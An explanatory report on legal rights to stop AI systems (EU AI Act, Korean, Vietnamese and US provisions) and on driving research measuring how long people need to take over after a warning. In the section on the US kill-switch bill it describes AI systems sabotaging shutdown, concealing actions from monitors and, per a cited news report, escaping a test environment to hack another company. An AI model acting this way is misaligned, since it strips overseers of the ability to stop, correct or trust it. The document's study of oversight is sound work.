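# Legal rights to stop AI systems and the time people need to use them

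## The right to stop a system and the time it takes to use it

A stop provision is a legal rule that gives someone the power to interrupt an automated system, or requires someone else to make that possible. Lawmakers and regulators have written such rules for cars, factory machines, aircraft, weapons, trading software and, more recently, AI systems. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system have, where appropriate, a "stop" button or a similar way to interrupt it. These rules all exist for much the same reason, which is that machines fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and a person who sees the failure should be able to stop the machine.

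Whether a person can stop a system in time often depends on a few seconds. For example, a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person behind the wheel reads. A lorry has jackknifed 200 metres ahead and blocks every lane. The car cannot handle this, so it sounds an alarm to tell the driver to take over, but it keeps its speed and will reach the lorry in 7.2 seconds. The law allows the driver to brake at any moment, and the brakes work. If the driver needs eight seconds to look up, make sense of the scene and press the pedal, the car hits the lorry before the driver can use the right to brake. If the driver needs six seconds, the car still hits the lorry at about 56 km/h, because stopping from 100 km/h takes nearly 50 metres even with hard braking (8 m/s² here).

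### Permission, means and usable time

A stop provision may supply permission, means and usable time. Permission is the authority to intervene. Means are the working controls, such as a pedal, a button or a command that the system obeys. Usable time is harder to define, but it covers the conditions under which a real person can notice the problem and act on it before the harm occurs. If the rules authorise a hospital manager to suspend a diagnostic tool but the manager must ask the vendor to switch it off, the manager has permission but lacks the means. A bus passenger sitting next to a control that only staff may touch has the means but is not allowed to use them. The driver in front of the lorry has permission and means but lacks usable time.

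Research on AI oversight makes similar distinctions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill and a correct understanding of the situation, from the feasibility of the intervention, meaning that a suitable action exists and can work in the circumstances. Overseers also need timely information, they argue, because the time between the first cue and the failure limits what anyone can do. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things reviewers must have: usable information, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and some way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal".

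Other accounts leave time implicit. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reports four requirements for an effective overseer: epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains causal power as having the means to intervene, and self-control as being in control of one's own actions, for example not being tired or drunk. An overseer who knows the system well, has a working button, is wide awake and wants to do her job seemingly meets all four requirements, but she could still fail if the event is over in two seconds. Causal power could be read to include being able to intervene in time, but then most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

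It is practical to treat usable time separately from the permission and the button because only measuring people can show how long they take to stop a system. A lawyer can find the permission in the text of a rule, and an engineer can test the button before anyone switches the system on. The time a person takes depends on the hazard and on what the person was doing when it appeared.

Some overseers have enough time to decide whether to intervene. *Secure human oversight of AI* contrasts overseeing autonomous vehicles with overseeing AI in the courts, where time pressure is lower. A judge who doubts a computer-generated risk score can wait until the next day to decide. In such settings, oversight depends mostly on whether the overseer has the permission and means to intervene and is willing to disagree with the machine.

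### What the person is doing when the hazard appears

Someone who is already watching the road is better placed to intervene than someone who is reading. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard terms for these roles. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), three of which matter most for stop provisions.

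At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. If the car drifts towards the kerb in a bend, the driver must notice and correct it without any alarm. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, but the person must take over when the system alerts them, for example when a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot get around. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within its set conditions. If a component is failing, a driverless taxi pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help by itself. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot safely go on.

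The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the kind of attention a person must give. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive and so may legitimately not know what the road looks like when the car signals for help. The standard also specifies that the levels describe the role the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does, so a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. A legal rule can therefore depend on supervision that the driver is not providing.

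A takeover request is the signal a system uses to hand over control. One example is a chime and a flashing symbol on the dashboard shortly before the lane markings run out. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", and UN and UK vehicle rules use the term "transition demand".

Outside road traffic, people more often talk about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the usual military definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, while a weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. For example, an air-defence battery has a human in the loop if it waits for an officer to approve each launch, and a human on the loop if it launches by itself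 unless the officer cancels. If the officer has ten seconds to cancel, the veto window is ten seconds.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the US Department of Defense should give up terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which one applies depends on what one counts as part of the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if one counts steering, or the decisions to switch the system on and off, but the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop if one counts only the control of speed and distance. This is a good objection, but for stop provisions one can avoid much of it by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs approval, it doesn't act. If the person has only a veto, the action goes ahead, and a slow overseer has in effect consented. Carnegie Council's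 *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* says that the pace of information and decisions will often make a suitable intervention impossible.

Driving researchers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently from the military, which causes confusion. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) classifies drivers by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the situation. Someone who steers and watches the road is in the loop, and someone who watches while the car steers is on the loop. Being on the loop in this sense implies paying attention, whereas the military term implies only the power to override, which an officer may hold while looking at another screen.

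### Setting the time needed against the deadline

A person who is going to stop something has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and make the movement that does it. The time needed is the sum of these:

*time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + moving*

The corresponding measurement in driving research is takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines it as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers generally identify that input by a turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent. Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, but this measures something different because a driver can grab the wheel by reflex before knowing where to steer.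 The stages can also overlap (a foot may move to the pedal while the eyes are still searching), so it is best to treat the sum as a checklist of what the time has to cover.

The time budget is the time available for a takeover. It runs from the takeover request, or from the first visible sign of the hazard if no request comes, to the collision or the limit of what the system can handle. For a car, it is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed, assuming the car keeps its lane and speed, so 200 metres at 100 km/h gives 7.2 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) states that when the budget is shorter than the takeover time, drivers may have too little time to perceive, assess and respond, and the risk of an accident rises.

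A budget longer than the takeover time is still not always enough, as the lorry showed. Stopping takes time too. The stop latency is the time between the command to stop and the moment the hazardous activity has ceased: if a crane's load swings for four seconds after the operator releases the lever, the stop latency is four seconds. The last useful moment for a human action therefore comes before the end of the budget:

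*deadline for action = time budget − stop latency*

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, is ten seconds away from erasing the only copy of a database, and a stop command takes two seconds to reach it. The deadline for action is then eight seconds. A person can prevent the harm only by acting before that deadline, so an overseer who needs nine seconds to press the stop button cannot save the database.

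The time budget assumes constant speed, so it needs a small correction when the car brakes. From 100 km/h at 8 m/s², a car takes about 3.5 seconds to stop and covers 48 metres, which it would have covered in 1.7 seconds at its original speed. The right amount to subtract is therefore 1.7 seconds (half the braking time, if the braking is steady). This gives the driver facing the lorry a deadline of about 5.5 seconds, not 7.2, so six seconds is too long. Subtracting the whole 3.5 seconds would give 3.7, which is more cautious but would wrongly count some drivers as too late to stop.

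Liang and colleagues instead write the time budget as takeover time plus a takeover buffer, a margin the designer adds so that the driver can manoeuvre and an error in the predicted takeover time does no damage. The six-second driver had a buffer of 1.2 seconds but needed 1.7 seconds for braking alone.

Nuclear safety engineers independently developed a similar comparison between the time available and the time required. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method for estimating how likely plant operators are to fail at a task, divides the time required into detection, understanding, decision and execution. The available time starts when operators receive the cue and ends when the action is "no longer beneficial", for instance because the reactor core is already damaged. The method counts the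 plant's own response as part of the time required. If operators must cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the time required includes the whole cooldown, not just the turning of the valve. Analysts could instead subtract the stop latency from the time available and get the same result, provided they count it exactly once. Omitting it is more dangerous than counting it twice, and is an easy mistake to make when a button responds instantly but the machine takes longer to stop.

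The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also treats both times as distributions, because some crews are slow and some accidents develop fast. Comparing them gives a probability that the person will be too late, which usually reflects the uncertainty better than a yes or no.

### Why the evidence comes from driving, and how far it carries

These times are easier to measure in automated driving than in any other setting. The car issues a takeover request at a known instant, sensors on the wheel and pedals record when the driver acts, and speed and distance determine how much time the driver has. In a simulator, researchers can safely present many people with the same stranded vehicle and change one thing at a time, such as the alarm or the task that had occupied the driver. Researchers have therefore published many studies. Liang and colleagues, whose review covers 100 articles, note that simulators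 and real cars can give quite different takeover times, so the figures call for some caution even when applied only to driving.

A driver's takeover time could be too long or too short as an estimate for the crew of a power station or an air-defence system, and it is hard to say which without measuring the crew. Drivers are members of the public, whereas these crews have trained for the job. Training probably shortens the time they need, at least in an emergency they have rehearsed. But professional work also adds steps that a driver never has to take. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method accounts for operators having to walk to the equipment, collect tools and put on protective clothing, and it has a separate category for coordination between teams.

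Drivers and remote overseers also have different interfaces. A driver sees the hazard directly through the windscreen and has a pedal underfoot, while a remote overseer sees only what the screen shows, possibly late. The Carnegie Council lists network lag and missing information among the delays that make remote oversight riskier. Lag delays both the picture sent to the overseer and the command sent back.

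The hardest cases are hazards with no physical position. When a lorry is 200 metres away, anyone can work out when the car will reach it. With an AI agent about to send a payment or delete a file, there is no distance to measure, and people may not see the harm coming. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can work at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against them, especially when their actions are irreversible. The comparison still applies, but somebody has to establish the time budget from the system's design or logs, and it may be a fraction of a second.

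Other hazards can't be detected from any single event. Gaube and colleagues note that signs of trouble in AI systems may emerge only in aggregate. If a hiring program wrongly rejects applicants from one group, each rejection can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only after hundreds of them. An overseer who then stops the program at once protects later applicants, but it is too late to prevent the earlier rejections, which happened before anyone could have noticed the pattern.

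## Reading what a stop provision grants

Five questions are enough to find out what a stop provision grants:

- Who may stop the system?
- What exactly stops?
- What evidence must there be first?
- What state must the system end up in?
- How quickly must it get there?

Anyone present may press the red button beside an escalator, and the sight of someone in trouble is evidence enough. The steps stop at once, which can injure other riders. In *The Law of Stop*, a long study of legal powers to halt machines and AI systems, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) uses the escalator as the simplest case. He also shows that people may fail to stop a machine even when the rules are this clear. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders had permission to press the button, the means to do it and far more time than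 they needed, but they passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

The answers are harder to find for AI systems. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who may use them, what they shut off and when using them is justified. Perez analyses stop provisions along four dimensions: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. These do not include time, which an overseer with only seconds to act most needs to know about.

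### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Broadly, these are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), uses an AI-controlled insulin pump as one of its two running examples. If a hospital uses the pump on its wards, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

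Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The word "effectively" is the best basis in the article for an argument about time. If a faulty pump can deliver a dangerous dose in one minute, a nurse who looks at its screen every ten minutes is hardly overseeing it effectively. Paragraph 2 supports the same argument because it defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and stopping the pump after an overdose does little to prevent harm. But a court would have to infer a time requirement from these words, because neither paragraph contains a figure, a phrase such as "in time", or a test of when oversight is effective.

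Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The pump's manufacturer could fit an automatic limit on the dose, which works no matter how slowly the nurse reacts. It could also tell the hospital to have a nurse watch the screen, which is cheaper but makes the patient's safety depend on the nurse's reaction time.

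Paragraph 4 lists what the assigned overseers must be able to do. Under point (e), the stop provision, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

Therefore, only the people the deployer has assigned to oversee the system may stop it. Point (e) does not give that right to the patient who feels faint or to a visitor who notices that the pump is running too fast. Perez adds that no public authority may use the button either.

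Point (e) lets them stop "the high-risk AI system", but its wording is loose. Because it joins "intervene" and "interrupt" with "or", a manufacturer might argue that a nurse who can adjust the dose does not also need a way to halt the pump. The term "similar procedure" also covers much more than a button. AESIA reads the point as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system "and/or an associated procedure". On that reading, a telephone call to the manufacturer's support desk might count as a stop, even if no one answers for twenty minutes.

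Point (e) requires no particular evidence, so the overseer may act on a suspicion. This saves time because nobody has to prove a fault or ask for permission first.

The system must stop in a safe state, meaning one in which it no longer creates an unacceptable hazard. As Perez points out, the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one, and for many systems, switching off does not make them safe. A pump that stops delivering insulin cannot cause an overdose, but a patient who depends on it can become dangerously ill after some hours without insulin. A payment system that halts halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without crediting the other. It might need twenty seconds to complete or reverse its open transfers, and those seconds are part of the stop latency. A duty to reach a safe state therefore makes the stop better, but it can also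 give the overseer an earlier deadline to act.

Point (e) contains nothing about time. It doesn't limit how long the system may take to halt or require the provider to leave the overseer enough time to press the button.

All of paragraph 4 is subject to a qualifier, "as appropriate and proportionate". This could weaken the duty. The maker of software that ranks job applicants could argue that a stop button is not appropriate, because the recruiter can ignore the ranking. The qualifier could also strengthen the duty, since a regulator could argue that a stop for a fast and dangerous system is proportionate only if it is fast. A third reading, which makes sense as engineering, is that if no person could react quickly enough, a button alone is not appropriate and the system needs automatic limits. All three arguments are plausible, and the Act doesn't settle which is right.

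Recital 73 helps a little in interpreting the provision. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it but which create no duties of their own. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, high-risk systems should include mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". This wording covers timing but leaves it to the overseer. The recital also favours built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which would protect people even when the overseer is late. Two people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications, and under the recital this check should not cause unnecessary delays. The recital mentions no other delay.

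### The deployer's duty to suspend

Article 26(5) separately requires the deployer, here the hospital, to monitor the pump on the basis of the manufacturer's instructions for use. If the hospital has "reason to consider" that using the pump as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, and suspend its use of the pump. This threshold is fairly low, because the hospital need not wait for an injury. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions that guide the monitoring, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of discovering risks. The deployer also judges for itself whether it has a reason to suspend use.

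In Article 26(5), "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform. The duty to suspend follows in a separate clause with no time limit. The Act sets fixed periods for reporting incidents and correcting systems, but not for the person using a system to stop it. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An authority that finds a risk can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

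No single length of time could suit both an insulin pump and a program that marks exams, but the Act could have required each provider to work out and publish how much time its overseers have to stop the system. The instructions for use would be an obvious place to publish this, since they must already describe the oversight measures.

### When the duties apply, and the draft standard

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(5) binds anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical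 devices, which would include the pump. Machinery will get separate AI rules. The wording of Article 14 is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text.

Standards bodies may specify the missing time before then. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. Its contents page, reproduced in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses called "Reaction timeframe", "Safe state transition" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last title suggests that the drafters expect some AI systems to be too fast for any person to intervene.

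DIN, the German standards institute, publishes only the contents page of the draft for free. It sells the text from €105.20, and BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, has an option to read it and comment. The wording of the clauses is not openly published, and a heading can't show whether a provider would have to calculate a reaction time, test it on people or merely write something down. The clause on reaction timeframe takes up less than a page, since it and the next two clauses all begin on page 14. That is enough space for a duty to determine a timeframe, but probably not for a set of values for different kinds of system.

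The contents page also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Alert-triggered intervention resembles the role of a Level 3 user, who responds to an alarm, while continuous monitoring resembles that of a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road. Article 14 does not distinguish an overseer who is already watching from one who has to be alerted first. The final standard would correct that weakness if it tied the reaction timeframe to these categories.

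DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and still lists it as a draft standard, although the public enquiry closed on 7 October. The final version will be voluntary but could have a large legal effect. When the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page for a related standard on quality management. If the EU cited this one, a company that followed the clause on reaction timeframe would have a strong answer to anyone who called its oversight ineffective.

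### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea wrote a stop provision for AI several years before the EU did. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask those who develop, use or provide intelligent information technology for an "emergency shutdown" of the technology and the services that rely on it. The request must be necessary to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and whoever receives it must comply unless there is good cause not to.

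This trigger allows a stop before anyone is hurt, and it does not depend on the company's assessment of the danger. But imminent harm leaves little time for an official request. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots starts driving onto pavements at speed. Someone has to report it to a ministry, an official has to judge the danger, the ministry has to reach the right person at the company, and that person has to send the command. If each step takes fifteen minutes, the robots stop an hour after the first accident or near miss. Article 60 sets no time limit for any of these steps and does not specify what state the robots should end up in.

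The robots may also have no shutdown function to activate. The Minister of Science and ICT may recommend that companies adopt one, but cannot require it under this article. A company that ignored the recommendation might be unable to carry out a shutdown request, and could claim this as good cause for not complying. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and has no dedicated institution. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

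### Vietnam's response to serious incidents

Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly notify the authorities and fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system. State agencies may also require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary.

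Article 12 makes clear who must stop the system, but both powers apply only after an incident, so they can prevent further injuries but not the first. The duty to stop falls on the companies that made or supplied the system. Deployers and users, who are usually closest to the hazard, must record the incident, notify others promptly and help with the repair. A hospital that did only what Article 12 requires would report the faulty pump and wait for the manufacturer to suspend it, even if a nurse could unplug it sooner.

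A transitional rule in Article 35 lets the authority act before an incident. It covers systems that were already running when the law took effect, for eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance and for twelve months elsewhere. During that period the authority may request a system's suspension or termination if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Under these two articles, the state can halt a new system only after an incident.

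### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed of these texts, but it is only a bill. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could adjust by rule which companies and systems the law covers.

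The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
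- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident "has occurred." If the incident is the ten deaths, the order comes too late to prevent them. But concealing actions or interfering with a shutdown also counts as an incident, and a system could do either long before it hurts anyone, so an order could still prevent physical harm. Somebody would have to detect the concealment first, and the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving the order. The bill also asks the Department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, when there is credible evidence of a risk. These measures would be part of the rules on what companies must be able to do, while the emergency power to give orders would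 still depend on an incident.

None of the four kinds covers events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and it would make no sense to shut a model down because a test had succeeded. But the exclusion might also have covered the event that preceded the bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the sponsors acted after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. That happened during an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the test was still going on.

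The bill sets no fixed time for the stop. A company under an order must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify users and operators, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The bill does set deadlines for reporting and review. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, the Secretary has five days to answer, and the company has 60 days from the order to go to court. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

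The bill allows penalties of up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain the ability to shut down, and up to $20 million for each day of a violation of the emergency-order provisions. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports both figures correctly, but the Washington Examiner describes the higher one as $20 million per violation. A company that defied an order for ten days could face a penalty of up to $200 million under the daily rule, instead of $20 million.

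A daily penalty discourages a company from defying an order for a week, but gives it little reason to build a shutdown that takes one second rather than one hour. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown command failed in an emergency could perhaps rely on this clause.

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to respond, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. This is fast for a government and a large company, and could be fast enough against a model that people are using to prepare an attack over several weeks, but it is too slow to stop an AI agent that is ten seconds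 away from erasing a database.

### California's plans

California has tried several times to put a stop provision into law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that calls for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). Whoever drafts the measures will need to answer the five questions.

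The PAUSE Act, an earlier Californian bill that did not become law, concerned companion chatbots. If a user credibly expressed a crisis for a second time within 72 hours, the operator would have had to keep the chatbot from producing any more conversation until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. Because the chatbot would have stopped before the review, nobody would have had to act quickly. The same design would be harder to use for an insulin pump or a car on a motorway, where the pause itself can be dangerous.

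### How rare binding provisions are

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement. They are the EU's AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or a customer's use of it, for example by letting a regulator suspend a chatbot service that spreads illegal content.

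These numbers depend on which provisions Perez counts. A provision counts if it lets someone order that a system's operation or a service be interrupted, or if it requires someone to carry out the interruption or make it possible. An order to end a legal violation counts if obeying it may mean no longer providing the system, which is why Korea's newer AI law is included. Measures against a single user do not count. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey does not show that stop provisions are rare in law generally.

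The total of forty is also somewhat arbitrary. It includes thirteen companion-chatbot statutes from twelve US states, none of which imposes a duty to stop anything. If they were counted as one, the seven binding instruments would be a quarter of 28 instead of about a sixth of forty, and the number that reach a running system would still be three.

The shortest fixed deadline for an actual stop that Perez describes is in California's AI Transparency Act. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output with the required disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Four days may be quick enough for a missing label. The provisions that deal with injury and death have no comparable figure:

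| Provision | Who may stop | What stops | Evidence | End state | Time for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e), from December 2027 or August 2028 | The assigned overseer | The high-risk system | None required | A "safe state", with no definition | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5), same dates | The deployer | The deployer's own use of the system | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk | None | None ("without undue delay" for informing others) |
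| Korea, Article 60(3), in force | The developer, user or provider, at the request of a central agency head | The technology and services based on it | Need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | None | None |
| Vietnam, Article 12, in force | The developer or provider; a state agency may require it | The system, by suspension or recall | A serious incident | None | "Promptly" for developers and providers |
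| US H.R. 9917, a bill | The company, on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security | Inference, user access, particular accounts or the whole system | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | None, but the company must preserve weights and records | None ("as soon as practicable" for confirming the stop) |

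## Measuring how long a driver needs after a warning

Stop provisions for AI do not specify how much time a person needs to use them. Researchers have measured how long drivers need to take over a car after a warning, and most have used much the same method.

### How a takeover experiment works

The participant sits in a driving simulator, which may be anything from a desk with a monitor to a full car body on a moving platform. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, such as reading a magazine. Then a takeover request sounds, and the computer records when the participant looks up, takes hold of the wheel, and steers or brakes.

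For example, participants in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* worked on an n-back task, a memory test of comparing each new item with one from a few steps earlier. They were asked to take over at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself, when it was seven seconds from a collision scene on a two-lane motorway. Each participant went through nine takeovers and rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from minus ten to plus ten seconds.

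Repeating takeovers gives researchers more data from each person, but it also leaves participants better prepared than ordinary drivers. After eight takeovers, a participant expects another, while a driver on a long motorway trip may have forgotten that a takeover request can come at all.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into noticing, understanding, deciding and moving, much as in the sum for the time needed, but separates getting the hands and feet into position from steering or braking. Researchers can't observe the decision, but they can time when the driver's gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. A driver watching a film might look up half a second after the warning, see the road after one second, grip the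 wheel after 1.5 seconds and brake after 2.5 seconds. The takeover time is then 2.5 seconds.

Laboratories identify the first deliberate input in different ways. Some use the thresholds of 2 degrees of steering and 10 per cent of braking, some measure how sharply the steering accelerates, and others describe the moment only as an input on the wheel or pedals. Liang and colleagues leave out studies that stop timing when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, partly because earlier experiments had found that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready whatever the situation. A measurement that ends there would miss most of the extra time drivers need in a difficult situation.

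### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. These studies reported 520 mean or median takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The extremes came from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, with a mean of 0.87 seconds, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore depends heavily on what researchers chose to test. More than half of the 520 times came from highly urgent situations, in which a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants had to react as fast as they could.

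Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes drivers faster or slower. The within-study analysis used experiments that tested two conditions side by side, such as the same road with and without a phone in the driver's hand. Only the phone changed, so the difference in times shows its effect. The between-study analysis compared all 520 times across experiments. This used far more data, but experiments with phones may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The third method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimated the effect of each condition while holding the others constant, and allowed for some studies producing slower times than others for unknown reasons.

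The table shows how much each condition changed the average takeover time, in seconds. The between-study figures are differences between group averages. The model's figures are changes from a baseline of 2.15 seconds, which is for a Level 3 driver who is looking at something without holding it, hears the request, and faces an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider.

| Condition | Within studies | Between studies | Model |
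|---|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Visual task, such as reading | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Request with sound | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Request with vibration | −1.41 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| Other traffic | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 | not analysed | not analysed |

The comparisons within a row differ slightly. For sound and vibration, the within-study figures are relative to a purely visual signal and come from five studies or fewer.

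The row on sound shows why one method would not have been enough. In comparisons between studies, drivers who heard a request were slower than those who did not, probably because experiments with higher levels of automation used audible requests more often and also gave drivers more time. When the model holds urgency and automation level constant, sound makes drivers about half a second faster.

Holding a device lengthens takeover time by 1.33 seconds in comparisons within studies, but by 0.56 seconds in the model. Part of the gap arises because the model's baseline is an urgent situation. The model multiplies effects, so holding a device lengthens any takeover time by about 26 per cent, which is 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation and 0.89 seconds in a relaxed one. If the driver in the baseline case holds a phone and also has to watch for other traffic, the estimated takeover time rises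 from 2.15 to 3.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay from holding a device mainly to movement. In another of their experiments, drivers took longer to bring their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the signal.

People responded one second faster to their second request than to their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Averages from those studies probably understate how long drivers need to respond to their first real request, which may come months after they buy the car.

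Age had no consistent effect, although older people usually process information more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

The averages leave out participants who did not react at all, because they had no takeover time to record. A short takeover time also does not prove that the takeover went well. In several experiments, drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe. One driver in 100,000 who has fallen asleep may cause a crash, and an average contains almost no information about that driver.

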